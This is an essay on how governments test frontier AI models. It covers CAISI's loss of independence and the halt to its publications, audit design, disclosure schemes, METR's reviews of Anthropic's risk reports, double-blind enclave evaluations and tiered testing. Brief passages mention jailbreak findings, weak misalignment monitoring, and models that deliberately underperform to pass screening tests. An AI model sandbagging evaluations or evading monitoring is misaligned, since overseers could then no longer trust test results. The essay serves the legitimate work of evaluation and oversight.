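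Chris Fall took over as CAISI's director and resigned in July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described his appointment as interim from the outset. Since then, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in CAISI's work. In October, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

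In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November 2026), two former government officials said anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argued that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer had put the UK budget at almost six times CAISI's.

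The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISI. It said that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership for the benefit of Americans. The response doesn't address whether anyone outside CAISI can change its findings.

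The reports contain no example of an altered finding. Reporting more directly to the White House could even help, because the people who read the test results could act on them quickly. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if a finding were altered. CAISI also has few defenders without a stake in its work. OpenAI has lobbied for more money and support for CAISI, which helps the agency but leaves it partly reliant on a company whose models it tests.

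### Research centres, a law and company auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors that developers don't fund. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. Their agreements restrict work for other clients, so they have no financial stake in the outcome. The Defense Department would designate some of them as third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409, which created a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Under the proposal, federal agencies would still make the final decision.

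The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the harder constraint. The order allows up to 30 days of access, and a week-long handover between teams would use nearly a quarter of that, so the centres and the agencies would have to work in parallel. The centres could catch the NSA's technical errors, but they might find it hard to resist pressure from the Defense Department, because they depend on it for contracts.

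A law could give CAISI more protection from the administration in power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit within NIST. That would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI, but not from replacing its director or ignoring its results. Congress would also need to give the director a fixed term, set a minimum budget and require regular reports to its committees. Such a law would take time to pass, and it could tie CAISI so closely to today's priorities that it struggled to take on new risks.

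The Trump administration's approach relies on companies to arrange their own safety checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to have an in-house team and an outside auditor checking the safety of their models by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

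The administration has not said how it will monitor any of this. When seven companies accepted third-party oversight in July 2023, their commitments also didn't specify who would audit them or hold them accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) recommended making vague commitments more specific and improving public transparency. The new deadlines are an improvement, but a company can still choose its auditor and limit what the auditor sees.

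Letting companies choose their auditors and which reports to publish can by itself make audits much less useful. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each of five auditors independently has a 70% chance of finding it. If the company hires one at random, the fault stays hidden 30% of the time. If it hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, the fault stays hidden 83% of the time. Companies should therefore have to register every audit before it starts and disclose all the results, at least to the government testing body. They should also hire auditors for several years at a time, so that they can't drop one after a bad report.

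## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Government testing bodies withhold some information, often for good reasons, but readers can't easily tell whether the reasons are good. Omissions can mislead, as when a company publishes only its most favourable audit. Under the transparency principle, testers should be as open as possible about their methods as well as their results. Methods are harder to publish safely. A score of 58% alone is of little use to an attacker, but readers can't judge it without knowing about the tasks, the settings and the grading, and some of those details could help someone misuse the model.

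### Why testers can't publish everything

Some test material is dangerous in itself. A set of questions about weapons may contain the knowledge it is meant to test for, and readers could use the record of a successful jailbreak to repeat it until the developer fixes the fault.

Developers also have commercial secrets, above all their models' weights. They grant access on condition of confidentiality, and a testing body that publishes more than it agreed to may not get access to the next model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

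Published test questions can end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered. They also cite Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for the large models that governments most want to test.

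Test questions can leak even if nobody publishes them. Testers usually send them to a company's model over the internet, and the company's servers receive them as readable text. The company can promise not to keep them, but the testers can't verify this, and a copy could still end up in a training set by accident.

Different secrets have to be kept from different people. A testing body should tell the developer about a jailbreak immediately but not publish it until it is fixed. It should withhold test questions mainly from the developer, which could train its models on them.

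### The Canadian scheme

The July 2026 post by Canada's industry department, ISED, sets out a scheme for deciding who should see what. Evaluators should start from maximum transparency and withhold material only after deliberate thought. Every report should contain at least:

- the purpose of the test and the contexts of use it applies to
- the method, meaning what the test measures and how
- the model or system tested, with its settings
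- the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest

ISED wants evaluators to describe their methods in detail. If a judge model graded the answers, the report should give the judge's version and prompt, and explain how much people checked its grading. Evaluators should also state what languages the questions are in, when they were written, and whether any of the answers change over time, as the name of Canada's prime minister does. If most models already score near the top, evaluators should report that too, because small differences in scores then mean little. How much to disclose also depends on the system's risk and likely impact.

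The scheme has three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can see more under suitable controls. Developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it.

ISED identifies three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold. If a dataset contains dangerous information, they should publish how they made and checked it, perhaps with some made-up examples. They can send jailbreak methods securely to the developer or members of the Network and give the public only a general description. To limit contamination, they should withhold part of any benchmark they release.

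ISED doesn't set time limits on secrecy or suggest who should review decisions to withhold information. Both are worth adding, because a jailbreak that the developer fixed two years ago may no longer need to be secret, and the staff who withheld it have little reason to revisit that decision.

### An invented report on biological risk

Suppose a testing body wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone with little training to work with dangerous pathogens. The body has 200 private questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. With its safeguards off, the model answers 116 correctly (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 65%). Biologists who tried the same questions averaged 40%.

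The testers then switch on the safeguards, and a red team finds a jailbreak that gets harmful answers to 18 of 20 requests. The developer fixes the fault, and the jailbreak then fails on all 20. The table applies the Canadian scheme to this report.

| Item | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and context of use | In full | In full | In full |
| Model version, settings and safeguards | In full, after release | In full | In full |
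| Overall score, interval and biologists' average | In full | In full | In full |
| Score for each laboratory technique | Withheld | In full | In full |
| Questions and answers | How experts wrote and checked them, with a harmless example | In full, after vetting | Same as the public |
| Grading | Judge model used and how often people agreed with it | In full | Same as the public, because the rubric contains answers |
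| Jailbreak | Its existence, its success rate and the result of the repair | Method, if they test similar models | Full record at once |
| Limits of the result | In full | In full | In full |
| Conflicts of interest | In full | In full | In full |

Some of these choices are debatable, such as whether to publish a high overall score. The case for publishing it seems stronger, because legislators and health officials need it to judge how much depends on the safeguards. Publishing could attract people who want to misuse the model, but the score contains no laboratory advice and comes from a version without safeguards, which the public can't use.

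The case for publishing is weaker for scores on individual techniques, which would show an attacker where the model helps most. These scores would also add little for other readers. If the 200 questions cover eight techniques equally, each score rests on 25 questions and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 percentage points.

The public version should state the limits of the result, even though they make the report less reassuring. After twenty failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the test provides no evidence about other jailbreaks. The report should also explain that answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as helping a novice do it.

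Testers can withhold questions from the developer only if the developer hasn't already seen them. If they ran the test on the developer's servers under a no-logging promise, they should disclose that in the report, because the promise affects how much readers can trust later scores on the same questions.

### When the missing evidence matters

Even a well-chosen public version can leave readers with the wrong impression. Anthropic published one version of its August 2026 risk report and kept another for internal use. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by the non-profit METR, is based on the internal version and gives a rare view of how the two differ.

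Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

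Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because strong monitoring might still work on a more capable model, but limited ability offers no protection once a model no longer has those limits.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its check. Without that statement, readers would not have known whether Anthropic had removed anything or influenced the conclusions.

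METR's next review, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research, had different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

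METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and warned that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the investigation, quotes this warning. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies from earlier in the year, says that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those noted in the text.

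The two notices give readers quite different reasons to trust a conclusion, without revealing any secrets. Government testing bodies should publish similar notices. In the invented biology report, the testers could state that they withheld the questions, the scores by technique and the jailbreak method, and that none of these would change their overall finding. They should negotiate the right to make such a statement as part of the access agreement, before anyone knows what the test will find.

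### Ways to check a secret test

Even with a redaction notice, readers still have to trust the testers. Outsiders can check some claims without seeing everything, most simply if the testers split a benchmark at random, publish one part and keep the other secret. Suppose a later model scores 82% on 400 published questions and 70% on 400 secret ones. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and is probably due to contamination.

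With only 40 secret questions, the margin would be about 15 points and the same gap would prove little. Another reason ISED keeps back a large share is that developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones and train on those. That could raise scores on both the published and secret questions, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the training.

#### A neutral host

In its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), NIST tests models on outsiders' datasets in a closed environment and keeps the whole test secret. In its July 2026 road map, NIST (2026) also invites developers to submit models and plans a public leaderboard that lists each model by name, with its scores and their uncertainty.

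Outsiders will be able to see how named models compare on the same unseen data, but they have to trust NIST with both the data and the models, and they can't judge the questions for themselves. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. The tests are about image analysis, according to NIST's launch notice, so AITE does not yet test for dangerous abilities. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, including some with sensitive but unclassified data.

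#### Confidential computation

Software that keeps each side's confidential material hidden from the other would make a neutral host less necessary. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement to study this with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes such software and releases it as open source. They want to make rigorous tests possible when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). CAISI expects to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

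OpenMined's software has since had a real trial elsewhere. Google DeepMind announced in August that outside evaluators had used it to test one of its models without either side seeing the other's material, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe. The method relies on a secure enclave, a set of chips that encrypt whatever they hold in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain the procedure, which works roughly like this:

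1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the hash with one made from source code that anyone can inspect.
3. Both sides approve the test code. Either can hide parts of its own code, but the enclave restricts the hidden parts to a list of operations that can't send data out.
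4. The developer uploads the model's weights and the evaluators upload their questions, both through encrypted connections.
5. The model answers inside the enclave, the evaluators receive the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's institute ran another with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

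This went much further than a 2024 trial in which the UK institute and Anthropic used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that writing and approving that test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and that only 71 seconds of this was computing time. Agreement between the organisations will probably take longer when the secrets are real.

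The 2026 pilot had its own limits. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was far from Google's best by then. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude against them. Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers. A government with more sensitive questions might insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result.

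If only overall results leave the enclave, evaluators also cannot read transcripts to look for cheating, refusals and broken tasks, or check an automated review of those transcripts. The method therefore suits question sets better than long agent tests. The signed hash identifies only the software, so evaluators need separate evidence that the weights belong to the model customers will use. They could compare the tested model's answers to harmless questions with those of the public version.

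#### A second government

Another testing body can repeat a secret test if it has the right clearances and its own access to the model. The public then needs only a short statement of findings from each body. The second test is useful only if the body that runs it is free to disagree in public. Repeat testing also depends on political goodwill, as Britain reportedly learned when it lost access to new US models for a time in September 2026.

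None of these methods replaces the others, because each leaves something for outsiders to take on trust:

| Method | What an outsider can verify | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back questions | Whether a model does worse on questions it should not have seen | That the secret questions have not leaked |
| AITE | How named models compare on the same unseen data | NIST's security and the quality of the questions |
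| Secure enclave | Which software ran, if the participants share the signed record | The chip maker, the cloud company and the quality of the questions |
| Second government | That another team reached a similar result | That both teams tested the same model and were free to disagree |

### How CAISI's assessments disappeared from view

US testing became less open in 2026. Reuters found that by 11 May the Commerce Department had removed from its website the 5 May announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The department and the White House didn't immediately respond to questions about the removal. The text is still available in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

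The Wall Street Journal reported an explanation in June, in an article carried by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter told the paper that White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order.

President Trump signed that order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

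Under the same order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration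 was working closely together, but the statement the paper printed neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for these tests, which cover only cyber capabilities. It did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). An official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

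The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In late October, Cairncross's office wrote to the group refusing to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The evidence that CAISI was told to halt some publication is good but rests on anonymous officials. From around the second week of June, it was under instructions not to publish assessments of particular models, but it kept testing models, working with other agencies and issuing guidance, including its November draft on uplift. AITE, which has a planned public leaderboard, belongs to another part of NIST. Officials tied the halt to the implementation of the order, so the completed framework could have been a reason to lift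 it in August, but it is unclear whether they did.

The reported instruction also went further than the order required. The order provides for secrecy about a cyber benchmark, but CAISI's earlier assessments covered subjects such as mathematics and the political narratives in Chinese models. The order gives no reason to keep assessments of those subjects secret.

### The arguments for and against US secrecy

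Security officials have a serious case for secrecy. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as an emerging means of attack as well as a strategic asset. A realistic hacking test may use unfixed software flaws or draw on what US intelligence knows about foreign hackers. Publishing such a test would help attackers and ruin it for future use. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with testers who must keep it confidential.

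In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (June 2026), Merve Hickok writes that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures in isolation, but she criticizes its gaps in transparency and accountability.

The Federation of American Scientists wants independent assessors to check the NSA's work. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. Early access to a model that finds security flaws could be very valuable to a bank or a power company. Without public criteria, a firm that doesn't get access can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on the functions organisations perform.

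The security arguments justify hiding the tasks, the attack methods and probably the threshold. They are much weaker as reasons to hide the programme's rules, such as how a company applies, who makes each decision and how a firm becomes a trusted partner. If the framework document mixes these rules with secret material, officials could redact that material and release the rest.

British practice also weakens the case for withholding every result. The UK institute published Claude Mythos Preview's success rates on expert hacking challenges and a simulated network attack without releasing the tasks. Readers could compare its later findings on GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's more favourable summary. US assessments could allow the same comparison for other models if CAISI were free to publish them.

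The NSA could start by publishing yearly counts of the models it has assessed and the models it has designated. Monthly counts might reveal too much, because there are so few leading developers that readers could identify a model from a single new designation.

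## Choosing when the principles conflict

Testing bodies would fall short of the six principles even if they had no secrets to keep. Openness can conflict with security, and outside participation with confidentiality, but a body free to publish everything would still run out of time before a launch. Some conflicts also come from measurement. The settings that show what one model can do may invalidate a comparison with another, and results from tasks hard enough for this year's models may not be comparable with last year's.

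### Breadth and a timely answer

Time spent testing one risk leaves less time for others. Testers can cover many risks briefly, cover a few in depth or ask for more time. Brief testing gives less confidence in each result, and in-depth testing leaves some risks unexamined. Extra time does little to inform a release decision if the developer won't delay the release.

Official guidance doesn't settle the matter. NIST recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short, but concedes that they can't meet every objective. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first and refers readers to the *Science* paper on proportionality.

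Mougán and colleagues start from a rule of EU law that any measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. They apply each condition to tests a regulator might require of a developer.

A suitable test gives enough information about a particular risk. It should be realistic and rigorous, and measure something that matters to how the model could cause harm. It should also be sensitive enough to detect a change in ability, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails.

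A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as informative. The burden includes staff time, computing, and how far the test intrudes on the developer's business, such as by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

Even a necessary test can be disproportionate if its burden clearly outweighs what it reveals. The regulator should consider how risky the model seems, how certain that estimate is, how large the developer is, and whether the developer caused its own difficulties. A company that sets its launch date before arranging any tests would therefore have a weak case for a shorter test.

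Mougán and colleagues illustrate this by comparing three existing tests for the case of someone who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, and is cheap to run. BountyBench is closer to an expert's working conditions but needs several connected systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. All three count as necessary because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide as cheaply. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if signs of higher risk appear.

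This argument doesn't bind a testing body that uses its own staff in the same way, but most of the reasoning still applies. The main gap is that Mougán and colleagues compare tests for the same risk, which doesn't help a manager divide ten days between biological risks and fraud. To make that choice, testers need the joint statement's criteria of severity, likelihood and society's resilience. There is also no agreed way to measure the information a test provides, so part of the decision remains a matter of judgment.

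### Testing in tiers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a similar recommendation in an external study, which doesn't represent its official position. The study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes two tiers of tests to help decide which models pose a "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Every general-purpose model would first take efficient tests for general ability, manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set level and showed no warning signs would usually skip the second tier. More capable models, and any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to tests for specific dangers.

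UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they suggest that a model is a relevant improvement on the best earlier models, staff spend another one to two weeks tuning by hand, developing new attacks and doing some expert red-teaming. A big jump or a worrying finding leads to several weeks of full red-teaming, sometimes with a human uplift study.

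A model that goes through all three tiers in turn would need at least five weeks, if "several" means three or more. That is longer than the 30 days of access in the US executive order. UK AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to the final one. This would save time, but testers would be less certain that their results apply to the released version, and nobody has defined "similar enough".

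### A screen can miss the model that matters

In tiered testing, a short first test may clear a model that needs a deeper one, because some models need more time and computing to show their abilities. In AISI's cyber tests, one recent model's 80% time horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. A first test limited to 2.5 million tokens that flagged models at one hour would have cleared it. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, such a test is most likely to fail on the models that worry governments most.

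Tiered testing can also miss narrow dangers. Vanschoren warns that a model with modest general scores may still be able to help with a cyberattack, but the study's own first tier has no specific test for cyber or biological risks. Evaluators would therefore not run the biology tests on a mediocre model trained on biology unless they knew what it was for.

One good solution is to make the screening test easier than real life as well as cheaper to run. If a model can't exploit a flaw when testers have pointed to the faulty code, it is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. Success with this help proves little about what the model can do alone, so testers will have more false alarms to follow up. But they can put much more trust in a failure, provided the model really failed at the task.

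Testers should therefore sort results into clear failures, warning signs and inconclusive results. A run that stopped at its token limit or ended in a refusal is inconclusive. Mougán and colleagues would move to more demanding tests when the first results suggest a higher risk, are inconclusive, or are saturated (too close to the maximum to be informative). They argue that the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

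Testers can use early indicators other than a score to decide whether to look deeper. Mougán and colleagues suggest indicators including the training data, how widely people will use the model and whether its weights will be public. Testers could also run the screen at two token budgets and treat a steep rise in the score as a warning. Twenty tasks with up to 5 million tokens each use at most 100 million tokens, the same as one full attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from small ones.

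None of this works well against a model that underperforms on purpose, because it can also underperform on an easy task. That is another reason to do in-depth studies of some domains that passed the screen.

### A plan with 30 staff-days

Suppose a testing body has 30 staff-days before a launch and wants to cover six domains: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, fraud, manipulation and loss of control. A screen takes 2 staff-days per domain and a deep study takes 10. Six deep studies would take 60 staff-days, twice what the body has. Screening all six takes 12 staff-days and one deep study takes 10, which leaves 8 to read transcripts, check the graders and write the report.

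The plan works if one screen raises a flag. If none does, the team should still spend the 10 days on a deep study, preferably in the domain where a missed danger would do the most harm. If the screens for biological weapons and fraud both raise flags, two deep studies would bring the total to 32 days, which is over budget even without time to check the results. The table shows the main options.

| Option | Days for tests | Days left for checks and reporting | What the body gives up |
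|---|---|---|---|
| Study biology only | 22 | 8 | An answer on fraud before launch |
| Study both for 5 days each | 22 | 8 | Tuning and expert time that might have settled either question |
| Screen only four domains, then study both | 28 | 2 | Any evidence on two domains, and most of the checks |
| Get 10 more staff-days and study both | 32 | 8 | Staff time from other work, or a timely answer |

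The third option is possible only if both flags appear among the first four screens, so it makes sense to screen the domains with the worst potential harms first. Even then, the third option is a poor choice, because unchecked results from two deep studies could be worse than a sound result from one. Splitting the time equally may leave everyone as uncertain as before if a half-length study finds nothing.

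If the body can't borrow staff or delay the launch, it should study biology, where the harm could be far larger and harder to reverse. It should report that screening flagged fraud and that nobody has yet studied it in depth. The developer could keep stricter fraud filters in place after release until the body has studied the risk, so that the screening result still has some practical effect.

If each screen has an independent 20% chance of raising a flag, two or more will do so about 34% of the time, and none will about 26% of the time. The body should therefore decide how it would handle a second flag before screening starts, while nobody has a stake in which domain loses out.

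### Standard settings and tuned settings

To compare two models, testers want to give them the same prompt, tools and computing budget. But the same settings can suit one model much better than another, so the comparison partly measures how well the settings fit each model. If the testers tune the settings for each model, they measure more closely what each can do, but a difference in scores may then reflect how much effort or skill they put into the tuning.

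Both effects can be large. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The institute also says that current methods often transfer poorly from one model to another.

METR ran into the same problem when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the same tasks, the estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate (AISI often uses 80%) fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 minutes for o3, and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (METR, 2026). These changes are within the wide margins of error. But when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so at least part of the difference was probably real.

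The choice between standard and tuned settings can change a decision. In a hypothetical case, Model A scores 60% and Model B scores 52% with standard settings, but after tuning, A reaches 63% and B reaches 70%. If a developer has agreed to restrict any model that reaches 65%, B crosses the threshold only with tuned settings. An attacker would tune the model too, so the decision should be based on the 70% score, even though A did better in the standard test.

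The Network's guide recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. How strictly they should standardise the way models produce those answers depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should hold the prompt constant when testing whether it works better with one model than another, but adapt it when looking for the limit of a model's ability.

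Testers can also standardise the effort instead of the settings, for example by allowing each model two days of tuning and 50 trial runs. UK AISI has moved in this direction with a common checklist for elicitation experiments across its teams. This makes results somewhat less comparable, because two days will go further with a model whose predecessors the team already knows well. It may also understate what a difficult model can do if that model needs a third day.

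Running both a standard test and a tuned one is usually best if the budget allows. Testers can use the tuned score to check a model against a threshold and the standard score to compare models, as long as the report labels both clearly. This requires extra runs, and having two scores may tempt readers to quote whichever one suits them.

For the computing budget, testers can often get both numbers from a single set of runs. They give each model up to 50 million tokens per task and record how many it had used when it succeeded, then count the successes within the first 2.5 million tokens, the first 10 million and so on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the same range of budgets to compare generations of models. This method is imperfect because an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may use them less efficiently at the start than one with 2.5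 million.

### Updating a test and keeping the trend

Under the iterative principle, assessments should keep up with progress in AI. But to measure how fast a danger is growing, a government needs to repeat the same tests, and those tests eventually become too easy.

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model was clearly better than earlier ones, but it was hard to tell by how much.

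One option is to keep the test unchanged. For its published cyber trend, UK AISI keeps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results remain comparable. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The long end of the scale also depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

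Keeping a test unchanged doesn't guarantee that its results stay comparable over time either. METR found that its results depended more on choices in the analysis as its tasks became too easy. When it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less (METR, 2026).

The alternative is to add harder tasks and accept some disruption. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The change lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

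With the larger set, METR's estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 to 131 days, which means growth of 6.9-fold a year rather than 4.6-fold. The difference came mostly from changing the tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. To show the trend since 2019, it had to join old estimates for the earliest models to new ones for the rest.

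METR made a bigger change in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is a different ability from solving coding tasks, so it needs its own trend line.

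When a new test measures the same ability as the old one and differs only in difficulty, testers can link the two by running some models on both. Suppose an older model solves 50% of the tasks in the old set and 20% in the new one. Its odds of success fall from 1 to 0.25, so by this measure the new set is four times as hard. If a newer model solves 60% of the new set, its odds there are 1.5. Its odds on the old set should be about four times as high, or 6, which is a score of 86%.

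This calculation uses the simple model of ability and difficulty from the NIST report on statistical methods, and treats all the tasks in a set as equally difficult. It also assumes that a harder task is harder for every model, which isn't quite true. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. Testers should therefore use several older models to make the link. Open-weight models are good choices because a testing body can keep its own copies, so no company can withdraw them.

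Testers must also adjust any threshold when they change the tasks. If the developer agreed to act at 50% on the old set, the equivalent on the new set is 20%. A model that scored 30% on the new set would be over the original limit, but it would look safe to anyone still using the 50% threshold. Keeping the old threshold therefore makes the rule much weaker, even if nobody intends it. Vanschoren proposes that the authorities update thresholds along with benchmarks every six months, which is sensible if they run the old and new versions side by side at least once.

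### Whether the joint statement ranks the principles

In its 2024 joint statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes attaches "to the extent possible", or nearly the same words, only to transparency and reproducibility. A reader could infer that the other principles should take priority when they conflict with these two.

A few words are weak evidence for that reading. "To the extent possible" more naturally means doing as much as one can than being allowed to do less whenever another principle competes. And the principles without the phrase can't be absolute, because no testing body could cover every harm with every method. The members soften some of these in other ways, calling for assessment across a system's life "as appropriate" and allowing testers to focus on priority risks. It is fairer to conclude that the members left open how to resolve conflicts between the principles.

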